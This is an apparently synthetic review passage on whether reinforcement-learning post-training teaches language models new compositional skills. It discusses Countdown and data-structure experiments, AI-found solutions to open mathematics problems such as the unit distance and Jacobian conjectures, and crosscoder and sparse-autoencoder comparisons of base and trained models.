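In Countdown, the model has to choose which steps to take and in what order, whereas a nested function call specifies them. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, use the shape of the expression to separate longer problems from new combinations, which other studies tend to mix. They trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on puzzles with three or four numbers. With 32 samples per puzzle, the models solved 68 to 75 percent of puzzles with five numbers and 41 to 45 percent of those with six.

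To test new combinations, Park and colleagues removed every training puzzle based on the shape A/B + C, including larger versions such as A/B + C + D. The trained model still learned to use these shapes correctly. The base model could already write all of them, but it very rarely used them for the puzzles they fitted, even with 512 times the training budget. So the model gained the ability to tell when to use these combinations, which weren't new. The researchers decline to say whether this counts as new reasoning.

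Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw something similar with problems that can be solved forwards or backwards, where one method usually suits a problem much better than the other. One model had learned both methods but chose between them at random. After reinforcement learning, its score on longer problems rose from 47 to 96 percent, largely because it learned which method to use. Models that had learned only one method ended at 51 and 58 percent.

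Park and colleagues also show that the number of steps is a poor guide to difficulty. Every puzzle with four numbers takes three operations, but the smallest model's answers were right 88 percent of the time when their main operation was a division with two numbers on each side, and 61 percent of the time when it had one number on the left and three on the right, as in A/(B − C/D). To write an expression like that from left to right, the model has to choose the division before working out the divisor. One could keep the product formula by treating this choice as an unusually hard step, but then "more reliable steps" would include planning, which is much of what people mean by combining skills.

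### A conflict over single-step training

*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest challenge to Wang and colleagues. Its tasks involve updating data structures, such as arrays and search trees. One version of each model practised single operations, such as inserting a value into a list. Another practised sequences of operations and had to give the final state. Both trained for 30 steps on small problems and were tested on problems up to about three times as large.

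Training on sequences of operations improved the model's performance on sequences and mostly preserved or improved its performance on single operations. When the model trained only on single operations, it often got better at those but improved little on sequences. The gains on sequences were marginal when a sequence repeated the same operation, and small or absent when it mixed insertions and deletions. There was almost no gain on a task that required the model to split a list repeatedly, process the parts and merge the results. In a small trial with software tools, training on requests that needed one tool call transferred poorly to requests that needed several.

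This conflicts with the finding that practice on single operations makes longer problems solvable. The choice of model is unlikely to be the reason, because both groups tested Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The tasks and the training differed in several ways that could matter:

- **Room to improve.** Wang and colleagues' models started with rewards near zero. In the split-and-merge task, the single operations were nearly perfect before training, so GRPO had little to learn from them.
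- **Length.** Wang and colleagues tested at most five operations. By the task's definition, splitting and merging a list of 20 numbers takes 97. At 95 percent accuracy per operation, the product is 0.7 percent, and at 99 percent it is 38 percent. Nearly perfect steps are therefore compatible with almost total failure.
- **Variety.** In Wang and colleagues' systems, a longer problem mostly applies the same kind of operation again. He and colleagues also required models to switch operations and to bring together results from separate branches.
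- **Amount of training.** Wang and colleagues' runs used about 102,000 outputs, and He and colleagues' used about 19,000.

The result for repeated insertions is the hardest to reconcile with the product formula. If accuracy on single insertions rose from 90 to 95 percent, accuracy on ten in a row should rise from 35 to 60 percent. He and colleagues offer an explanation. A long sequence can put the model in situations that it rarely met while practising single operations, and its average accuracy in practice may say little about those. They prove that

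chance of failing the whole ≤ C · ε,

where ε is the error rate on single-step problems. C compares how often each situation arises in a whole sequence with how often it arises in the single-step problems, and takes the largest such ratio. If ten steps are all equally well covered, C is 10, and an error rate of 1 percent guarantees at most 10 percent failures. But if every sequence passes through a situation that makes up only one in 200 practice problems, C is at least 200 and the guarantee is empty.

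Their extreme case is a model that inserts the numbers 1 to T into a list, one after another, and always gets the last insertion wrong. With T = 20, it gets 95 percent of the single steps right but never completes the sequence correctly. Raising the average step accuracy to the 20th power would predict a 36 percent success rate for the full sequence.

In most other studies too, models learned to combine skills by practicing combinations, though the bouncing-ball programs in DELTA are an exception. In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning on separate mathematical skills often raised accuracy on each above 69 percent but helped little on problems that needed two together. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of existing problems so that the second needed the answer to the first. A 4B model trained on these pairs reached 69 percent accuracy on chains of three, compared with 40 percent after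 ordinary training on separate problems.

### Comparing the whole with the product of its parts

These results can be interpreted in two ways. The first is that combining skills is itself a skill, which a model can lack even when it has mastered every part. The errors in Yuan and colleagues' experiment fit this interpretation, as does the finding in *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) that recognising a composition and matching skills to its steps is crucial. The second is that the model could already combine the parts, and training made it do so reliably. Wang and colleagues' correlations and the improvement from 50 questions fit this interpretation.

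An experimenter can separate them by comparing success on the whole problem with the product of the step accuracies:

1. Choose problems whose intermediate results a program can check.
2. Give the model each step separately, with the correct result of the previous step, and estimate its success probability from many samples.
3. Multiply these probabilities for each problem.
4. Sample full solutions to the same problem and divide the observed success rate by the product. Call the result R.
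5. Do this for the starting model and for the trained model.

R stays the same if only the steps improved, and rises if the model learned to combine them. The total gain is exactly the gain in the product of the steps' success rates times the gain in R. Suppose a problem has three steps, each at 0.8, and the starting model solves it 5 percent of the time. The product is 0.51, so R is about 0.1. After training, each step is at 0.9 and the model solves the problem 60 percent of the time, so the product is 0.73 and R is about 0.82. The model succeeds 12 times as often, with a factor of 1.4 from better steps and a factor of 8.4 from better combination.

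Yuan and colleagues' figures allow a rough version of this test. For pairs of functions, the model trained on single functions has an R of at most 0.25/0.81, or about 0.31. The model trained on pairs solves 64 percent, so its R is at least 0.64, because the product can't exceed 1. By this estimate, R at least doubled, which favours the view that the model learned to combine. The weak point is the 0.81, which holds only if the second function is as easy to apply to a transformed string as to a fresh one.

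Wang et al. have the measurements needed to calculate R properly, but they report correlations instead. He et al. scored only final answers, because asking for intermediate results made the models less accurate. The same effect could distort this test, so the experimenter should ask for the steps in separate prompts and leave the prompt for the full problem unchanged.

An experimenter has to multiply the step accuracies separately for each problem. Suppose a model gets every step right on half of the problems and each step right half of the time on the rest. Its average step accuracy is 0.75, which predicts 24 percent success over five steps, but the model solves 52 percent of the problems. An experimenter who used the average would get an R above 2 purely because of the averaging. R can also exceed 1 for a real reason, since a model that checks its work can recover from a bad step.

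A rise in R still doesn't show that the starting model was unable to combine the steps. To test that, the experimenter can put the plan in the prompt, for example by telling the model to apply the inner function, write down the result and then apply the outer one. If this brings the starting model's R close to the trained model's, the starting model already had the ability and only needed prompting to use it. The test can't cleanly separate combining steps from doing them in tasks like Countdown, where the main difficulty is finding the plan, because the prompt would reveal the solution.

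The test also assumes that both models take the same steps, but training can change the steps a model takes. In the invented grammar of Abdulsalam and colleagues, the trained model merged several rules into a single move that was absent from pretraining. Because the rules are known, a program can label every move as a single rule, a valid shortcut or an error, and a valid shortcut can't be an old step done more reliably. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, which uses the same kind of grammar, describes a process with several phases, in the first of which the model gets better at single steps. An experimenter who measured only the start of such a run would see only the improvement in reliability.

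## What solutions to open problems can show

The problems in all these experiments had known solutions, or at least known methods for finding them. In 2026, language models also solved problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades. A model can't have memorised a solution that nobody had written down, so in that respect these results are more convincing than those from invented domains. But a new solution can still use a known method, so each case needs a closer look.

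### Was the problem really open?

The first check is to search the literature for an existing solution. In October 2025, OpenAI staff including Kevin Weil and Sébastien Bubeck announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and made progress on eleven more. Bubeck backed down and deleted his post after experts pointed out that mathematicians had already solved the problems, according to Live Science's *OpenAI's internal AI model just solved an 80-year-old math problem*.

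The mistake came from misunderstanding what "open" means on the website where the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects Erdős's problems. Bloom lists a problem as open if he doesn't know of a published solution. GPT-5 had found published solutions that he didn't know of. This was useful and showed that it could search well, but it wasn't evidence of new reasoning.

A search for earlier solutions should cover the proof's method as well as the problem's statement. GPT-5.2 Pro proved Erdős problem 281, and earlier proofs may have influenced its answer, but the mathematician Terence Tao judged the model's proof "rather different" from them, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*. A search can also miss a solution published in another field's vocabulary. Finding nothing is therefore much better evidence that a problem was unsolved if it is a famous conjecture, since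 many specialists would have heard of a solution, than if it is an obscure problem that few people have tried.

### Known tools in an unexpected place

Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in the plane can be one unit apart. His best arrangement was a square grid. The squared distance between two grid points is a sum of two squares, and some numbers can be written as a sum of two squares in several ways. For example, 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², so a point well inside the grid has 16 others at distance √65. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 makes that distance 1. With a well-chosen number in place of 65, the grid has about n^(1 + c/log log n) unit distances for some constant c, which grows only slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better.

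In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture. It constructed arrangements of n points with at least n^(1 + δ) unit distances, for a fixed δ above zero. OpenAI (2026) reports that the mathematician Will Sawin has since shown that δ can be 0.014. Sawin and eight other mathematicians published a shorter version of the proof, with comments, in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026).

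The grid points correspond to the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi where a and b are whole numbers. The natural way to generalise the construction is to pick a different number system of this kind and use more and more of its points. Sawin explains that this gives the same bound as Erdős's grid in every such system, so a mathematician who tried it would see no reason to keep changing systems. The model instead fixed a set of primes and used an infinite sequence of number systems of increasing degree.

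Most of the ingredients already existed. Number theorists knew that suitable sequences of number systems exist, and the step that produces many numbers of absolute value 1 resembles one that Ellenberg and Venkatesh had used for another purpose. The nine mathematicians differ on how original the result is. Arul Shankar thinks it shows that models can have "original ingenious ideas". Melanie Matchett Wood believes a similar group of experts would have found a counterexample if they had spent as much time looking for one as they spent studying the model's. Bubeck told Scientific American (*OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*) that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming".

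Jacob Tsimerman's experience counts a little against Wood's estimate, though he was working alone and Wood imagines a group. He had briefly tried to build a counterexample from number systems of bounded degree. He also thought of increasing the degree, but that seemed hard to control and likely to fail.

Bloom explains why people missed the construction without assuming that it needed a new kind of idea. To find it, someone had to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove what Erdős believed, think other number systems were worth the effort, and know the relevant theory. If one mathematician in ten met each condition, independently of the others, only one in ten thousand would meet all four. The probabilities multiply, as they do in a problem with several unreliable steps, and a model that has read widely and doesn't tire could be much more likely to meet each condition.

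Still, the combination was new to the people best placed to find it. Aaronson (2026) reports that the model's proof directly inspired a counterexample to another conjecture, which humans, including Sawin, constructed soon afterward. They already had the tools available but had not used them in this way.

### Lucky search or a new idea?

W. T. Gowers, another of the nine, was relieved to learn that the model had found a counterexample and not a proof. He could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things until one happened to work, although he doesn't say this happened.

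Blind luck is very unlikely to explain the discovery of a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture concerns maps whose output coordinates are polynomials in the input coordinates. It says that if such a map can be undone near every point, it can be undone as a whole. In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample in three dimensions that he had found with the company's model Claude Fable. The map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, so it cannot be undone as a whole.

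Tao analysed the example in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new. The map can be undone near every point only if a certain polynomial, its Jacobian determinant, is constant. If the map consists of three polynomials of degree seven, about 1,300 of the determinant's coefficients must be zero, but each of the three polynomials has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Tao concludes that a brute-force search would be highly unlikely to find such a map.

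Mathematicians later worked out a geometric explanation. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, and any of them could have been the original linear polynomial, so one can't recover the original pair from the product alone. But with a suitable normalisation, the product is enough to distinguish the pair from nearby ones. Tao shows that the counterexample is essentially a three-dimensional slice of this multiplication map, written in different coordinates.

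That explanation uses fairly elementary ideas, but it doesn't show that the model used them. The map is certainly new, but it could have come from an original idea or from a clever search through a structured family of maps. In *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, Cook (2026) describes asking Claude, a few days after the discovery, what mathematicians had believed about the conjecture. Claude replied that no counterexample existed. This is consistent with the training text containing none, though models can also fail to recall text they were trained on.

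The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is better evidence of a new method. The conjecture concerns systems of equations in which each equation fixes the difference between two unknowns, modulo some number. It states that finding values that satisfy just 1 percent of the equations is NP-hard, even if 99 percent can hold at once. NP-hard means at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that OpenAI released the proof in October 2026, along with 371 other results.

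Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist, had worked on the conjecture since about 2009. In a talk abstract that Aaronson (2026) reprints in *More podcasts, conversations, talks*, she describes the innovation as a new code construction. A code here is a way of writing a solution redundantly, so that reading a few places is enough to detect errors. Earlier proof attempts relied on two existing codes, the Long Code and the Hadamard code. In her talk, she showed where each attempt had got stuck and how the new code gets past both obstacles. Her judgment is more informative than general praise because she identifies what the earlier attempts lacked and how the new code supplies it.

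Moshkovitz, however, calls the construction "Hadamard with a noise test", which sounds like a known code with an extra check. Humans were also getting close. Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先* (2026) recounts that Dor Minzer of MIT and two doctoral students had used a new code to prove a weaker result, the 4-to-1 Games Conjecture. They rushed out their preprint in September after hearing that OpenAI might have a proof of Unique Games. The rumour came before the preprint, so the model probably hadn't read their work. But two groups turned to new codes at about the same time, so anyone who knew the field well could probably have come up with the general idea.

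The elliptic curve records show that a new answer can reveal little about how it was found. The rank of an elliptic curve measures how rich its set of rational solutions is, and record curves are very hard to find. Bischoff's *AI steals mathematicians' record for most complicated curve* reports that Claude beat the human record in days. The current record, in Dujella's *Rank ≥ 32* (2026), belongs to Noam Elkies, Zev Klagsbrun and Samuel Li. Elkies had announced an earlier record curve in 2006, and Klagsbrun persuaded him to resume the search in 2019 by offering computing power and fast code (Quanta Magazine, 2024). Nobody had seen the new curves before, so they could not have been memorised, but a new curve can come from faster searching as well as from a new idea.

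Even experts can miss what a model borrowed. Wood notes that OpenAI's unit distance paper didn't properly cite closely related earlier ideas. Readers assume that a human author who leaves out such work didn't know it, but a language model may well have read it. So before calling a method new, an expert has to look in earlier work for its parts as well as the whole, as when searching a training corpus.

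### New to mathematicians or new to the base model?

All of these judgments concern the new-method claim, which compares a solution with what people had written. They can't show whether the base model behind the unit distance proof would occasionally have produced the same argument or never come close to it.

The obvious test is to sample the base model on the same problem. OpenAI measured how often its models solved the unit distance problem with different amounts of computing, but its announcement doesn't mention a base model among them. Outsiders can't run the test, because the companies have not released the base versions of these models.

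The closest thing to a before-and-after comparison comes from First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems that their authors had already solved. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes testing a model on the problems while it was still in training. The model solved two at first and at least three more as training continued, by OpenAI's estimate.

This suggests that training helped, but later versions also had other advantages. The researchers sometimes suggested retrying strategies that had looked promising in earlier attempts, and for some problems they picked the best of a few proofs. Repetition alone can also look like progress, because a model with a constant 10 percent chance of solving a problem has a 65 percent chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts. OpenAI acknowledges that the process was not as clean as a controlled evaluation. The comparison also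 starts with a model that had already begun this training, not a base model, so it leaves out whatever the model had learned by then.

Even with access to the base model, an experimenter would find it hard to decide how much sampling is fair. Rybin (2026), in *On LLM Math Capabilities*, estimates that the model wrote at most one to two million tokens to find the unit distance proof. A base model that writes a thousand tokens at a time could produce one or two thousand outputs with the same number of tokens. If both models get the same number of attempts, the trained model can write about a thousand times as much reasoning. If they get the same number of tokens, the base model gets many attempts, each far too short to work through the problem. The experimenter should probably report both comparisons, because the ability to use a very long chain of thought may be much of what training added.

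Gowers suggests a way to measure a proof's difficulty that could make the test more practical. He counts the bits in the shortest set of hints that would let an expert reconstruct the proof. An expert without a k-bit hint could try all 2^k possibilities, so Gowers combines the search and the remaining work as roughly 2^k + t, where t is the time needed to finish the proof with the hint.

For the unit distance problem, a useful opening hint is "look for a counterexample". It takes one bit to state, but it conveys more information than that because most experts expected the conjecture to be true. Sawin proposed a later hint, to try number systems of increasing degree while keeping the primes bounded. Gowers thinks the complete list of hints would be fairly short. He guesses that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof of a related conjecture about distinct distances would need a much longer list.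 He calls this wild speculation, and the number of bits depends on who writes the hints.

The same hints could help compare a base model with its trained version. An experimenter would start each model with no hints, then add them one at a time until it completes the proof. Suppose the base model needs 15 bits of hints. If it would otherwise choose among the possibilities at random, it would find the proof unaided about once in 33,000 attempts. Training would then mainly have improved the choice of approach, as it did in the arithmetic puzzles of Park and colleagues. If the base model failed even with every hint, training must also have improved the ability to carry out the argument.

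### Separating the model from the search around it

A solution to an open problem can depend on the model's training, the amount of search, software around the model, automatic checkers and human help. Announcements rarely give enough detail to determine how much each contributed. Epoch AI, a research group that built a benchmark from Erdős problems, points out that companies and users announce successes but not failures. Their announcements also often omit how many attempts the model made and how much guidance it received.

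We need to know about the failures to judge how much searching a success required. OpenAI tested its model on a collection of Erdős problems, and the unit distance proof was one result. The Decoder describes a database of AI attempts on Erdős problems in which only 1 to 2 percent succeeded. Epoch AI counts 652 unsolved problems on Bloom's site. At a 1 percent success rate, trying each of them once would produce six or seven solutions. These would be real solutions, but a fair comparison would have to give the base model all 652 problems too.

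An average success rate also doesn't show whether more attempts would help. Rybin estimates that GPT-5.5 Pro solves 0.4 percent of minor open problems in one attempt. If it had that chance on every problem, 1,000 attempts at each would solve 98 percent of them. If it could reliably solve 0.4 percent of the problems and never solve the rest, further attempts would add nothing. Rybin thinks the second case is closer to the truth but wants more experiments.

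Software around the model can add search that the model wouldn't do by itself. OpenAI says it didn't use a system for searching through proof strategies when working on the unit distance problem. The start-up Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, about the limits of quantum speed-ups, by running an internal Claude model inside its own research software. Aaronson, who posed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis, doesn't know how much the software contributed. To find out, one could run the same model without the software for the same number of tokens.

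A proof checker can also help a model find a proof if the model runs it while writing, because the error messages help the model decide what to change. A checker run only on the finished proof confirms the result without helping to find it. According to *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026), the proof of that hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is 17.4 million lines long in the proof language Lean. A model could hardly write that much correct code without feedback from a checker.

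That proof also shows why it is hard to separate human guidance from a model's own reasoning. Alpöge, who got Anthropic's models to produce it in November 2026, is a mathematician. He could have suggested an approach, rejected a poor one or left everything to the models, and the finished code doesn't show which of these happened.

A few hints from an expert can save a model a great deal of search. Suppose a model proposes ten approaches at each of six points in a proof, and only one of the ten works each time. An expert who picks the right one at all six points supplies only about 20 bits of information, but a model choosing at random would find the right sequence about once in a million tries. The Riemann proof, which Alpöge and the models produced together, therefore doesn't establish what the models would have done alone. A full record of the work would help, because someone could then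 rerun the models with any suggestions from Alpöge removed.

Other results involved very little guidance. Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training in mathematics, solved a 60-year-old Erdős problem with a single prompt to GPT-5.4 Pro, according to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*. When OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol to prove the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem more than 50 years old, the prompt included an instruction not to give up, according to Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*. Such an instruction may prolong the search but contains no mathematics. Results like these are the best candidates for a test on the base model, because an experimenter can reuse the same prompt without reconstructing an expert's advice.

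## Comparing the two models' internal features

The tests so far rely on what a model writes. Anyone with the weights of both models can also compare what happens inside them. If reinforcement learning added something the starting model lacked, this comparison may show it, and lucky guesses would affect the result much less.

When a language model processes a token, each layer passes a list of numbers, called activations, to the next. In a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, the list has 1,536 numbers. Each number usually helps represent many unrelated things, so comparing the lists number by number reveals little. Researchers instead look for features, which are directions in the space of activations that tend to represent one recognisable thing, such as the end of a calculation step. A model can have many more features than activations because only a few features are active at a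 time.

### Finding and matching features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that finds features in a model's activations. With the settings used in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, it works like this:

1. Run the model on many texts and record the activations at one layer.
2. Multiply them by a matrix of trainable numbers, which gives a score for each of 12,288 candidate features.
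3. Keep the 32 highest scores and set all the others to zero.
4. Rebuild the activations by adding up the directions of those 32 features, each multiplied by its score.
5. Adjust the matrix and the directions so that the rebuilt activations come closer to the real ones.

Researchers then name a feature by reading the passages on which its score is highest. The whole set of features is called a dictionary.

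Two autoencoders trained separately number their features differently, so feature 500 in one has nothing to do with feature 500 in the other. A crosscoder avoids this by reading both models' activations on the same text and producing a single list of scores. Each feature has two directions, one for rebuilding each model's activations. If a feature is no use for rebuilding the starting model's activations, its direction for that model should shrink to nothing. The relative norm measures this:

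relative norm = ‖d_trained‖ / (‖d_starting‖ + ‖d_trained‖),

where ‖d‖ is the length of a direction. A value of 0.5 means that both models use the feature equally, a value near 1 means that only the trained model uses it, and a value near 0 means that only the starting model does. If the lengths are 1 in the starting model and 3 in the trained one, the relative norm is 0.75.

### Imitation and reinforcement on the same problems

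Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, used crosscoders to compare two kinds of training. They trained two copies each of Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. One copy of each model imitated correct solutions written by a larger Qwen model. The other was trained with GRPO and rewarded only for its final answers. They then trained a crosscoder on the middle layer of each copy and its base model.

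Most features had a relative norm near 0.5 after either kind of training. Imitation also produced a substantial number above 0.8, some close to 1. Other features were close to 0 after imitation, which means the copy had largely dropped them. After reinforcement learning, very few features were near 0 or 1. The same contrast appeared in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and in a crosscoder applied to the base model and both Qwen copies at once.

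The imitation result shows that the method can detect new features. But it is an imperfect check, because imitation also teaches the larger model's style. The method would count a feature for a favourite phrase as new, just as it would a feature for a way of reasoning.

Shi and colleagues also trained a separate crosscoder at each of five points in every run and listed the 50 features most specific to the trained copy. Under imitation, the list stayed much the same from early on. Under reinforcement learning, consecutive lists had almost nothing in common until near the end, which they interpret as slow, continuing change. But the lists could also differ by chance. If hardly any features are specific to the trained copy, the top 50 are drawn from many features with nearly equal norms, and small random differences between crosscoders would be enough to change which ones make the list.

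### Differences that the method creates

A crosscoder can also mark a feature as new when both models have it. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, trace this error to the penalty that the original design uses to keep most scores at zero. The penalty for a feature is its score times the sum of its two lengths. Shi and colleagues used the same kind of penalty.

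The penalty can make a feature seem absent from the model in which it is weaker. Suppose a feature has a score of 1 and its true length in one model is s. The crosscoder is trained to minimise (s − d)² + βd, where d is the length it assigns and β is the weight of the penalty. This gives d = s − β/2, or zero if s is below β/2. With β = 2, true lengths of 3 in the trained model and 0.9 in the starting model become 2 and 0. The relative norm is then 1, although the feature is 30 percent as strong in the starting model as in the trained model.

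The penalty can also split a shared feature in two. One feature with a length of 1 in each model adds 2 to the penalty, and two separate features, each with a length of 1 in only one model, also add 2 in total. A concept that both models have may therefore appear as two concepts, each belonging to only one model.

To catch such errors, Minder and colleagues take a feature that supposedly belongs only to the trained model and scale it to fit the starting model's activations as well as possible. They do the same for the trained model and divide the first scale by the second. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the trained model, and they count a ratio above 0.6 as a false difference. They also tested a revised crosscoder that drops the penalty and keeps only the strongest scores in each batch of text.

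| Comparison | Marked as new, original method | False among these | Marked as new, revised method | False among these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat versions | 3,176 | 2,132 | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat versions | 2,442 | 1,210 | 97 | 13 |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, before and after medical training | 246 | 235 | 0 | 0 |
| ProRL-1.5B and its starting model | 59 | 58 | 0 | 0 |

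The last row is relevant to the claim that ProRL took a model beyond its original abilities. The original method marked 59 features as new, but 58 of them were also present in the starting model. The revised method marked none as new.

This is good evidence that ProRL's long training added little to the features used in ordinary mathematics, but it has two gaps. The crosscoders learned from chats and written mathematics solutions, whereas ProRL gained most on logic puzzles, so they could easily have missed a feature that matters only in those puzzles. The revised method also favours shared features. Minder and colleagues explain that it selects a feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model over one that reduces it by 1.0 in a single model. The scaling check found 22 features with a ratio below 0.6 in the ProRL comparison, so a few may have become considerably stronger, though the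 Gemma chat comparison had 2,035 such features.

Both artefacts create false differences, so they could have inflated the number of new features found after imitation. They don't undermine Shi and colleagues' main result for reinforcement learning, which was that few new features appeared.

### What reinforcement learning amplifies

If training adds few features, it may work by changing how strongly the model uses existing ones. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* tracked this in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct at 13 checkpoints, from the start of a GRPO run to step 600. It used a single autoencoder trained on activations from all the checkpoints, so each feature kept the same direction and index throughout.

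Only about ten features changed substantially. The largest change at layer 27, near the output, was more than four times the largest change at layer 6. The amplified features responded to arithmetic operators, the edges of formulas, paragraph breaks and the start of new reasoning steps. Features for the objects and units in a problem became weaker. About 86 percent of the amplification happened in the first 50 training steps.

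The study describes the amplified features as formatting, which is a loose use of the word. The most strongly amplified feature responds to operators such as plus signs, and a model that writes out more of its arithmetic may be reasoning more carefully. The study also measured these changes at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, so it could have missed changes that arise only while the model works on a problem.

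To test whether these features cause the gain, the study steered the starting model by adding their directions at layer 27. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Right answer in the required format | Right answer in any format | Outputs in the required format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5.0 | 27.5 | 9.2 |
| Starting model with steering | 19.2 | 33.3 | 60.0 |
| After training | 17.5 | 30.8 | 53.3 |

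Steering reproduced the whole gain in strict accuracy, although the figure given in the abstract is around 80 percent. Random directions had no comparable effect, and doubling the steering strength reduced strict accuracy to zero. The changes in format-free accuracy are too small to distinguish from chance.

This is strong evidence that a short run mainly taught the model to present its answers properly. The evidence is weaker for longer runs, because the steering experiment doesn't show which features produced the later gain of about 11 points in format-free accuracy. The 29 newly solved GSM8K problems mentioned earlier came from a different model, which had already solved them in 23.5 percent of single attempts on average, so they were never far beyond its ability.

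### Switching reasoning features on and off

The same study looked for features that affect the arithmetic itself. It selected a small set of features that were active in the starting model's rare correct answers, distinguished hard problems from trivial ones, grew stronger with training and stayed active late in a solution. Removing this set from the trained model lowered format-free accuracy from 35.8 to 24.2 percent on GSM8K and from 20.8 to 11.7 percent on MATH-500. Removing a set of formatting features changed accuracy by less than one percentage point, and removing the arithmetic set barely changed the model's score on a test of general knowledge.

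Forcing the arithmetic features on in the starting model added at most 6 percentage points, compared with about 34 from reinforcement learning. The features stayed active throughout a solution in the trained model but gradually faded in the starting model. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* concludes that reasoning depends on a computation the model has to sustain, and that constantly forcing the features on can't replace it.

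The starting model already had the features, since the study selected them partly by their activity in its own correct answers, though this result could be a sign that training built the machinery that keeps them active. Solved examples in the prompt also nearly closed the gap on GSM8K without any training, so on easy problems the right prompt seems to be enough to produce the computation. On MATH-500, the examples recovered only 9 of the 25 points gained through training, which leaves more room for training to have added something new. A fairer test would switch features on at the right moments instead of all the time. Hybrid models apply this idea by having a trained model steer a base model as it writes.

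Shi and colleagues got larger effects from switching features on. From five tests outside mathematics, they took the questions that the base model got wrong and the trained model got right. They selected the features that were more active in the trained model on all five tests, which left 50 features for the 4B model and 16 for the 7B model. When they removed these features, the trained models failed between 14 and 46 percent of the questions, depending on the test. When they fixed the features at a high value in the base models, those models answered between 12.5 and 56 percent of the questions correctly. The effects also appeared on two tests not used in the selection. Shi and colleagues conclude that the base models already had the necessary knowledge but did not activate it.

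That conclusion may be right, but the experiment supports it less strongly than the scores make it appear. On the selected questions, the trained model starts at 100 percent and the base model at zero, so any disturbance can only move the scores in the expected direction. If a disturbance makes the base model switch at random to another answer on a question with four options, it will be right a third of the time, which is as much as the base models gained on at least half of the five tests. Shi and colleagues don't report a comparison with an equal number of random features, or say how amplification affected questions the base models had already answered correctly.

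The features may also reflect test-taking skill more than reasoning. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 20.1 percent on CommonsenseQA, whose questions have five options, so it did no better than guessing. The older Qwen2.5-7B scored 77.6 percent. The 4B model probably knew many of the answers but struggled with the multiple-choice format, and learning to handle that format could explain much of its rise to 50.5 percent after training in mathematics.

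A crosscoder can carry an ability from the trained model into the base model. In *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen2.5-3B with a version that had learned to call external tools through reinforcement learning. They replaced the base model's activations with the crosscoder's reconstruction of them, without amplifying anything. The base model then named a correct tool on 6.8 percent of prompts, averaged over 48 crosscoders, up from zero. The crosscoders had learned from both models, so they evidently transferred some of the trained model's ability. An experimenter who improves a base model with a crosscoder therefore has to check how much of the improvement comes from the crosscoder itself.

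Shportko and colleagues also reserved part of the dictionary for features of the trained model. Strengthening one of these features in the trained model raised the model's rate of naming a correct tool by 65 points on 40 prompts. However, the design sets the base model's direction for every reserved feature to zero, so these features are exclusive to the trained model by construction. The most distinctive reserved features mostly detected the template of a tool call, which again suggests format was a large part of what training changed.

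A feature can also control how a model reasons without making it more accurate. In *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025) found features that make a Llama model distilled from R1 start again, express doubt or wrap up. They steered the model with each of four such features on 100 mathematics problems, and the typical solution became 21 to 45 percent longer. Three of the features left accuracy close to its original 81 percent, and the fourth lowered it to 61 percent.

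### Attention heads and weights

Features describe what a model represents at one layer. Researchers can also compare the components that do the computing, such as attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to the current one. In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) looked for heads that start to matter after training. They estimated how much each connection between components affects the output and kept the strongest connections as the model's "circuit". They call a head emergent if it is in the trained model's circuit but not in the starting model's.

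When Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct to imitate worked solutions, many attention heads emerged and most of them stayed. About half had appeared by step 100. Under GRPO, only a few heads emerged at a time, and they appeared and disappeared as the reward rose and fell. This matches the crosscoder results on imitation and reinforcement. But when Park and colleagues applied GRPO to Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, many more heads emerged after step 500, in a pattern closer to imitation. They suggest that Llama had more to learn because it started out weaker at mathematics. If so, the small changes in Qwen models may partly reflect how much mathematics those models already knew.

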